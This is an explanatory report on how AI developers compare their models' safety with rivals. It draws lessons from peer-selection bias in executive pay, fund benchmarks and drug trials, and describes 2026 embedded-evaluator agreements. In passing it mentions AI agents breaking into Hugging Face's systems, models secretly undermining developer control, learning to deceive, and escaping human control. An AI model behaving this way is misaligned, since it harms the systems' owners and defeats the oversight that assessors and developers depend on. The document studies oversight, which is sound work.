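OpenAI and Anthropic have compared the safety of their models directly at least once. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's tests, which removed one of the main obstacles to comparing rivals.

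The results didn't always favour the tester's own models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests of misaligned behaviour, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more but also made more mistakes. Which behaviour is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

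The companies were still competitors testing each other's models. Each picked the tests it ran, so it could have chosen ones that its own models were likely to pass. Each also knew its own models much better than the other's, and neither presented the results as an exact comparison. The exchange gave each side some protection, because either could have retaliated against unfair treatment. Unlike the two companies' recent safety tables, it also produced results for a rival's model on the developer's own tests.

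Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that exercises like this could help a company judge how dangerous a rival's model is. Their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, is about companies that let such judgements affect their own safeguards.

### Comparisons that decide safeguards

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it.

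Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The exception in a 2024 revision was much broader, and the same wording was in force in 2025. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

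OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must stay more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim.

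Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version still allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon defined a model's danger partly by comparison with what was already available. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Microsoft considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considered whether a model provided help beyond existing research and tools, which may or may not include other companies' models. Under definitions like these, a competitor's release can lower a model's assessed danger without any announced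 change in safeguards.

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to their current commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists several changes to the company's policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The argument for these clauses is that refusing to help with a weapon may not make the world safer if anyone who wants that help can already get it from another equally capable model. Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and block some legitimate users. A careful developer that adopts them alone may fall behind a careless one without benefiting the public. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure and is easier to estimate than a model's total risk, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline.

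To apply such a clause properly, a company has to know what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Both are hard to judge from outside, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and their published scores may come from tests that aren't comparable. It can be hard for a company to judge even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, and it applied them as a precaution. A company under commercial pressure may also be inclined to underrate a rival's safeguards.

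A developer can judge a competitor's model correctly and still add to the overall risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that the overall risk stays the same only if the attacker knows about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

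The argument is weakest for accidents, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, because the people harmed haven't chosen the least safe model on purpose. They are using the one they have. In an invented example, a careless company has 10 million users and causes two serious harms per million, while a careful one has 90 million users and causes 0.5 per million. Together they cause 65 harms. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 200, although neither model is more dangerous than the worse one was before. The risk of losing control can add up in the same way. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does so is almost 2%.

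The broader fear is that standards will fall across the industry. If companies measure themselves against the least careful developer, one company's release with weak safeguards could lead several others to relax theirs at about the same time. Standards could also slip gradually, because each company compares its next step with a situation that earlier steps have made worse. Ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 2% would together raise it by about 22%, though every company could truthfully call its own contribution small.

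Other industries also use relative standards, but usually to stop safety from getting worse. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The conditions in OpenAI's clause would slow a decline. OpenAI couldn't become less safe than the competitor, and a public announcement would give outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI could still drop almost to the competitor's level. Anthropic's 2025 clause didn't require the company to stay safer than the competitor, and relied on the government to bring the overall risk back down. Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company using either clause, so it is unknown whether the conditions would hold up under commercial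 pressure.

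## What happens in other fields when organisations choose their own comparisons?

AI developers publish too few safety tables for anyone to measure statistically how they choose which rivals to compare themselves with. Finance and medicine offer thousands of such choices, and researchers in those fields have usually found that organisations favour comparisons that suit them. The researchers still disagree about how strong this tendency is and how much of it is self-serving.

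### Executive pay

US boards commonly set a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a peer group, a list of companies they regard as competitors for managers. A committee of the board picks the list, often with a consultant's advice, and the executives can typically comment on it. Most boards then aim to pay at or above the middle of the group, so including a few higher-paying companies can justify a raise.

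From 1995 to 2003 the New York Stock Exchange compared its executives' pay with pay at financial companies many times its size, but not with pay at any other stock exchange. Its chairman, Richard Grasso, ended up with a package worth $187 million. Faulkender and Yang (2010) recount the case in *Inside the black box* and give the Exchange's best defence, that it competed with those companies for managers. Grasso's predecessor went on to run the insurer Aetna and his successor came from Citicorp, so the list can look either self-serving or sensible.

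To tell the two apart, a researcher has to work out which peers a company would have named if it had ignored their pay. Faulkender and Yang did this for 657 large and mid-sized companies, using the first year of lists published under a 2006 disclosure rule. Each company could have picked from 899 others in the same stock indexes. They first estimated the probability that a company would choose each candidate, in the form

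P(chosen) = Φ(a + b₁ × same industry + b₂ × similar size + …)

where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine a and the b's. The other terms covered such things as index membership and whether senior executives had moved between the two companies. The formula left out pay. It gave a candidate of similar size in the same narrow industry a 62% chance of selection, and one that matched on neither less than 1%.

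They then matched each chosen peer with the unchosen company that had the closest probability. At the median company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives about $470,000, or 10.7%, more than their matches did. If boards had ignored pay when choosing peers, the gaps across companies would have cancelled out. The average gap was $1.19 million, because a minority of companies had very large gaps. The typical chosen peer paid more than its match at 55% of companies and less at 35%.

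Short lists were more biased than long ones. Companies with 16 peers or fewer had a median gap of 19%, compared with 6% for the rest. Faulkender and Yang suggest that a long list of high-paying companies is harder to justify. A short list also needs fewer high-paying peers to shift its median, as in the invented safety table discussed earlier.

Companies that chose higher-paid peers also paid their own chief executives more, by about 0.58% for each 1% increase in the peer group's median pay, after allowing for size, performance and pay at similar companies. Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011), in *Are all CEOs above average*, also found an upward bias, strongest among companies outside the S&P 500 index of large firms. But they report that raises closed only about a third of the gap between a chief executive's pay and the peer group's, so boards don't follow the group mechanically.

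### The talent explanation

A neutral rule accounts only for the factors the researcher includes. Companies with unusually able managers may compare themselves with others whose managers are also unusually able, and therefore highly paid. If the rule leaves out ability, this sensible choice will look biased.

Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, tested this explanation with a larger sample of 1,273 companies. They split the pay gap into a part predicted by signs of the executive's talent and a part predicted by signs of weak oversight. The signs of talent were the executive's past results, the size of the companies they had previously run and mentions in the business press. The signs of weak oversight were board structure, takeover defences and ownership concentration. An increase of one standard deviation in the talent part went with up to $1.8 million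 more in pay, compared with $184,000 for the weak-oversight part. Across their tests, the talent part had between two and almost ten times the effect of the weak-oversight part. Only the talent part went with better company performance later.

Having run big companies and often appearing in the press may be signs of an executive's talent, but they may also be signs of enough power to influence the board. In *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, de Vaan and DiPrete looked instead at changes to the lists of peer companies. They argue that talent is fairly stable, so if neither the company nor the peer has changed its chief executive, talent gives the board little reason to add a higher-paying peer or drop a lower-paying one. Using more than 1,400 peer groups, they concluded that many changes served to maintain the bias, and that talent could not generally explain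 it. A board may still learn over several years that its chief executive is better than it thought, which would make some of those changes reasonable.

De Vaan and DiPrete also point out that if a board thinks its chief executive is exceptional, it can name ordinary peers and openly pay more than most of them do. If it instead picks high-paying peers and pays their median, the executive may get the same money, but the salary will look average to shareholders. Even when talent justifies the pay, this hides the board's judgement that the executive is exceptional, which shareholders might want to question.

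The estimates also depend heavily on which neutral rule the researcher uses. The second study in the table, *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism* (Faulkender and Yang, 2012), followed 763 non-financial companies over four years.

| Study and rule | Period | How much more the chosen peers paid |
|---|---|---|
| Faulkender and Yang, first study | 2006–07 | 29.3% on average, 10.7% at the median company |
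| Faulkender and Yang, second study | 2006 | 14.1% on average |
| Faulkender and Yang, second study | 2009 | 17.0% on average |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, using Faulkender and Yang's first rule | 2006–08 | 13.3% on average |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, using Bizjak and colleagues' rule | 2006–08 | 3.7% on average |

The first two rows differ partly because the first study measured the gap as a share of the unchosen company's pay, and the second as a share of the average of the two. The last two rows are more informative because they come from the same data. Changing the definition of a neutral choice cut the apparent bias by almost three quarters, though it remained above zero.

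### Later evidence on pay

The second study by Faulkender and Yang compared peer lists from 2006, mostly drawn up before companies knew they would have to publish them, with lists from the next three years. The bias remained after publication began, as companies added peers with higher pay and dropped peers with lower pay. Among companies present in both 2006 and 2009, the pay of the median chosen peer rose by about $500,000, while average pay across the two stock indexes fell by about $460,000.

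The evidence that the bias did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it grew. When Faulkender and Yang weighted companies equally, instead of giving more weight to those with long lists, the average percentage gap rose only from 17.2% to 18.2%, which could easily be chance. They also found no sign that companies with more biased lists later earned better returns, though one might expect them to if the talent explanation were right. But the bias grew fastest at companies with new chief executives, who have had little time to gain power over a board. Those boards may have wanted to signal confidence in an unproven person.

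Bizjak and colleagues found early signs that disclosure reduced the bias. Using 11 years of data, de Vaan, Elbers and DiPrete found in *Obscured Transparency* that the bias fell over time but its link to pay grew stronger. They built their neutral lists from pairs of companies that had named each other. If company A names B only because B pays more, B has no such reason to name A, so mutual choices are more likely to reflect a real similarity.

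Boards seem to be moving towards simpler rules for choosing which companies to compare CEO pay with. *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse* (Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani, 2025) reports that companies increasingly use the peers in their industry closest to them in size. A board that follows such a rule has less room to pick peers that pay unusually well, although CEO pay has also become more similar across companies.

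One company's choice of peers can also raise CEO pay at other companies. Boone and Paz (2023), in *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market*, use data from 2006 to 2023 to isolate the part of peers' pay that came from the peers' own flattering lists. When that part raised average peer pay by 10%, pay at the company using those peers rose by 5.1% to 8.8%. The effect appeared even at well-governed companies that had chosen their own peers neutrally. Even a list drawn up in good faith, to reward a good manager, raises the benchmark for every company that uses that manager's pay as a comparison. The causal claim depends on the assumption that a company's hidden characteristics are unrelated to how its peers picked their own lists. Boone and Paz test this assumption in several ways but can't prove it.

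### Share prices and investment funds

A company can justify high pay by comparing itself with peers that pay well, but to make its share returns look good it needs peers with low returns. Lewellen, Park and Ro (1996), in *Self-serving behavior in managers' discretionary information disclosure decisions*, studied the comparisons of share returns that US companies must give their shareholders. According to Faulkender and Yang's summary of the results, managers overstated how well their own shares had done by choosing industry groups, peer companies and market indexes with low returns.

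The two biases run in opposite directions, which makes an innocent explanation harder to defend. If managers were simply mistaken about which companies resembled theirs, there would be no reason for the chosen peers to have high pay in one comparison and low share returns in the other. However, the studies cover different periods, so they don't show the same managers doing both. *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* found that about 57% of peers between 2006 and 2015 appeared in both a pay comparison and a performance comparison. A peer that pays well because it performs well would help a board justify higher pay but make its own company's returns look worse, which may limit how much the board can skew its choice of peers.

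Investment funds offer a clearer case because their returns are easy to check. A US share fund names an index in its prospectus, and investors judge the manager by whether the fund beats it. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that didn't match what they held. For instance, a fund that holds shares in small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. If the small companies' shares return 12% in a year and the large ones' return 8%, a fund that returns 10% beats its chosen index by two percentage points but trails the suitable one by two.

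Investors put more money into funds that beat their stated index, even after Sensoy accounted for performance on measures that fitted the funds better. Sensoy reads this as consistent with funds choosing indexes to attract money. But choosing a mismatched index in advance is risky. If large companies had done better that year, the same fund would have looked worse than it deserved.

A fund that changes its index after seeing the returns takes no such risk. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts*, collected benchmark changes by hand from fund prospectuses. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (2022), reports that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018. US rules let a fund compare its past returns with the new index and stop showing the old one after a year.

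The indexes that funds added had returned 2.39% less over the previous five years than the ones they already used, and 4.81% less over ten. A fund that had trailed its old index by 2% over five years could therefore appear slightly ahead of the new one with the same returns. Mullally and Rossi also used the neutral-rule method, comparing the added indexes with others that the fund could have picked. The added indexes had returned 5.56% less over five years than the index that best fitted the fund's strategy, according to Investment Advisor (2022).

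Some funds change their index because they have changed their strategy, but that would not explain why they prefer indexes with poor past returns. Funds with weak results, high fees and sales through brokers were the most likely to switch. Over the next five years, the funds that switched took in $70 million more than those that didn't. Investors may have had other reasons for investing in them, so the $70 million is weaker evidence of deception than the gap in index returns is of biased choice.

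Mismatched indexes have become less common among stock funds since Sensoy's study. Alpha Architect's *Self Declared Benchmarks* (2024) describes later research in which the share of funds with mismatched indexes fell from 34.2% to 27.2%, and their share of fund assets fell from 45.4% to 27.8%. It attributes the declines to more careful investors, oversight by institutions and competition.

A standard benchmark can make a whole industry look better than it is, without any manager having to search for an easy one. *Credit Where It's Not Due* reports that active bond funds beat their declared indexes by 3% over 36 months, but that the choice of index explains all of it. Many of these funds use one popular index that carries less risk than the bonds they own. The funds underperform indexes that behave more like their portfolios.

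### Drug trials

Unlike people who choose comparisons in finance, a drug company that pays for a trial against a rival's product can often alter the rival's results, because it also decides how to give the rival's drug.

In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and in about 90% of those the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The review was titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Those three results can't all be right if "beats" means better overall for the same patients.

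The dose was one possible cause. A trial that gives too little of the rival drug makes it look ineffective, while one that gives too much, or raises the dose too quickly, causes extra side effects. Heres and colleagues also pointed to the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the conclusions. A trial could have these problems even if every number in it was accurate. The many favourable results were of little help to doctors. Two years later, Johnsen and Jørgensen (2008) noted in *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* that systematic reviews still couldn't establish which of the newer drugs to prefer in normal practice.

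The pattern extends beyond antipsychotics. Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 48 earlier studies in a 2012 review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome as independently funded research, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independently funded trials came out positive, about two thirds of industry-funded ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms.

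Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in standard quality measures, such as risk of bias. One possible explanation for the favourable results was that sponsored papers drew conclusions their data didn't justify. A poor comparator could also pass those quality checks, because a trial can be carefully randomised even if the rival treatment is badly dosed. *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists inappropriate comparators among the problems that researchers associate with industry sponsorship.

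Some of the 1.32 could also have an innocent explanation. A company pays for an expensive trial mainly when earlier research suggests that its drug will win, so its trials should succeed more often than average. But that can't explain trials in which drug A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Studies of particular fields give mixed results. Of 11 studies of surgery, five found a link between sponsorship and positive outcomes and six didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, found no significant link. In that review, 32 of 40 industry-funded trials had positive conclusions (80%), compared with seven of 11 independent ones (64%). The ratio of those rates is about 1.26, close to the ratio in the Cochrane review. But with only 11 independent trials, the infant formula review couldn't have distinguished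 an effect of that size from chance, so it is weak evidence against one.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These were the most-cited trials, and doctors may cite successes more often than failures, which would raise both figures.

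### From pay and drugs to AI safety tables

Researchers could apply the neutral-rule method to AI developers by using rivals' release dates, prices and abilities to predict which ones a safety table would include. Using mutual naming would be even simpler. Anthropic and OpenAI have each named the other's models when advertising capabilities, so each evidently regards the other as a competitor. A reader could expect a developer's safety table to include the same rivals as its capability table, and ask why any are missing. Sometimes the developer will have a good reason, such as being unable to remove a rival's safeguards for a fair test.

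The method estimates what is normal from the choices organisations actually make, so it cannot detect a bias they all share. This limitation matters more in AI than in pay. If every developer compared the safety of its new model only with its own older ones, the formula would predict exactly that and show no bias. Bond funds had the same problem with their popular index. The method also needs a lot of data. Faulkender and Yang's first study had more than 8,800 chosen peers, whereas only a handful of companies build leading AI models.

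Finance differs from AI safety most in the numbers being compared. Companies and funds report pay and returns under common rules, much of the underlying accounting is audited, and the figures are the same whoever quotes them. A company's choice of peers can mislead readers about its position, but they can look up the companies it left out and redo the comparison. A safety score can change with the test conditions, and a developer that tests a rival's model sets those conditions, much as a drug company sets the dose of a rival's drug in a trial. The biases measured in finance therefore come from only some of the choices an AI developer can make.

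The antipsychotic trials suggest a check that doesn't require a neutral rule. If two developers each publish a test in which their own model is safer than the other's, readers know that the result depends on the test conditions, even if they can't tell which test is better. This check only works if developers publish results for each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

Benchmark switching applies more directly to AI developers. A developer that compares one release with its direct predecessor and the next with some other model has done something close to a fund changing its index. Readers can spot the switch by checking the previous system card, but they may not be able to compare the new release with its predecessor themselves. Investors can still look up the return of a fund's old index, whereas an older model's score may come from a version of the test that the developer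 no longer uses.

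## Who chooses and pays the outside assessors of AI companies, and on what terms?

As of December 2026, AI developers choose their own outside assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide how much to show them and, to varying degrees, what they may publish. Some assessors accept payment from the developer, while others refuse it. The terms differ even between assessors at the same company. "Independently assessed" can mean that the assessor published without asking the developer's permission, or that it reviewed one chapter of a report and needed permission to publish.

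### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

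On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In it, he pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, in some cases with access close to an employee's. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

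The same month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the other signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description bars a company from choosing its own assessor or sets a minimum level of access.

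A company could therefore comply with the accord and still break Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this may be happening. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its first embedded assessors in November but didn't mention Altman's promise.

### Seven agreements

Anthropic had named three evaluators by mid-October: METR; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats; and Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture.

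OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR was again one of them. The others were Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, which does interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

| Developer and assessor | Who chose, and who pays | Access | Who sets the questions | Control over publication |
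|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Anthropic chose; METR uses its own funds | Six people with close to employee access, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Anthropic chose; payment unclear | Limited | Anthropic's report sets the topic: its chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
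| Anthropic, Accenture | Anthropic chose and pays | More limited than METR's; details not settled | Broad areas agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI chose; payment unclear | Six people for four months; agreed models, data and staff | Apollo and OpenAI agreed four claims to test | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
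| OpenAI, Goodfire | OpenAI chose; payment unclear | Internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly OpenAI's need to monitor and debug training | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| OpenAI, METR | OpenAI chose; METR takes no payment | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
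| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI chose; no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A few models and selected tests for six weeks | Agreed topic: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Where payment is unclear at OpenAI, the best guide is the company's stated policy from 2025, which was to offer money to every assessor.

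Goodfire's work doesn't quite belong in this list, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outside readers little assurance because most of the findings aren't meant for them.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

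METR has the best terms of the seven. Anthropic gave six METR staff members company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. It encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because METR also works with other developers and they could leak. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share even these details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

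METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories that the two sides defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow topic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, it gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public. Only METR has reached the highest level, which adds employee-like access.

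SecureBio is at the lowest level. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when a developer is about to share information that could help someone build a weapon. But it also means Anthropic will decide whether to offer SecureBio better terms after seeing its review.

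Accenture's position is more awkward because of its financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluations directly but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

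Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, including Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

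By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is too big to depend on one client, but Faculty is much smaller, and a large share of its evaluation work could soon come from Anthropic. Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, which would spread the income across more clients, but it would still have an interest in selling those developers' products.

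These terms came out of a negotiation. Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had written that they shouldn't have it. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to the story. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

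The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models could carry the method to a rival, even by accident. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a model learned to deceive because of a particular training method, for example, the method would be valuable to competitors, but the public would also need to know about it to judge the risk.

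### Publication at OpenAI, from approval to redaction

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers as an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts allowed testers to use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided they didn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information and got its written approval before publishing anything.

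Confidential information included unreleased models, everything they produced, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. An assessor that found a serious problem before a model's release therefore couldn't warn the public without permission, and couldn't explain the rule that stopped it. After OpenAI released the model, its outputs no longer counted as those of a non-public model, but the assessor still needed approval to publish.

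OpenAI said that it reviewed outside assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It listed several that were published after such a review, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. The list doesn't show how many reports, if any, OpenAI turned down.

Suppose ten assessors examine a company's models, four find a serious problem, and the company must approve each report before it is published. If the company approves all six favourable reports but only two of the unfavourable ones, 25% of the published reports are unfavourable, compared with 40% of all the reports. This could happen even if every published report were accurate and every assessor honest. An assessor might also tone down a finding to get it approved, and these percentages wouldn't show that.

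The payment terms were more protective. OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, and some declined it. No payment depended on the results. This rules out a fee for a good verdict, but the hope of being hired again could still bias an assessor.

Under its 2026 terms, by contrast, Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In the invented example, readers would now see all ten conclusions but might see much less of the evidence.

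Apollo can also describe the conditions it worked under and the questions it couldn't answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. These rights reverse the rule in the 2025 excerpts that kept the contract terms secret. If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers how much that weakens its case.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because employees may be wrong or have only partial knowledge. But a company is least likely to confirm the most damaging information. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

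Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If OpenAI's tests catch deception well in the released models but miss it in the internal one, the public report could include the good result but not the bad one. That omission would matter because OpenAI's internal models are often its most capable. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them.

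In December 2025, none of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks committed the company to letting outside assessors report without suppression. The 2026 agreements give some assessors clearly better terms. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR, and OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo's findings just for being unfavourable. Neither company extends these terms to every assessor it works with, and SecureBio, for example, still needs Anthropic's approval.

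In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal and sensible for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. But without a deadline, it could also delay bad news until after a product launch.

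### How much can OpenAI's assessors see?

An assessor who can't see the evidence gains little from being free to publish. Several researchers argue that OpenAI's terms provide much less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, is one of them. Korbak argued that embedded auditing can only work if auditors get an employee's level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

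Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

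The last rule matters because an assessor often doesn't know what to ask. Documents cover the questions an outsider thought of, while an engineer may mention a failure that isn't in any document. Engineers have good reason to stay quiet if they must be on an approved list or if their employer will hear about the conversation beforehand.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is offering more than before. Apollo's six people will spend four months inside the company, a combined total of roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators on site.

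Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also criticised the company for approving the members of some assessors' teams. Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for checking a visitor, but they would become a problem if OpenAI used them to exclude its critics.

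Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in English in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at first. According to Chen, the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and Apollo can ask for more.

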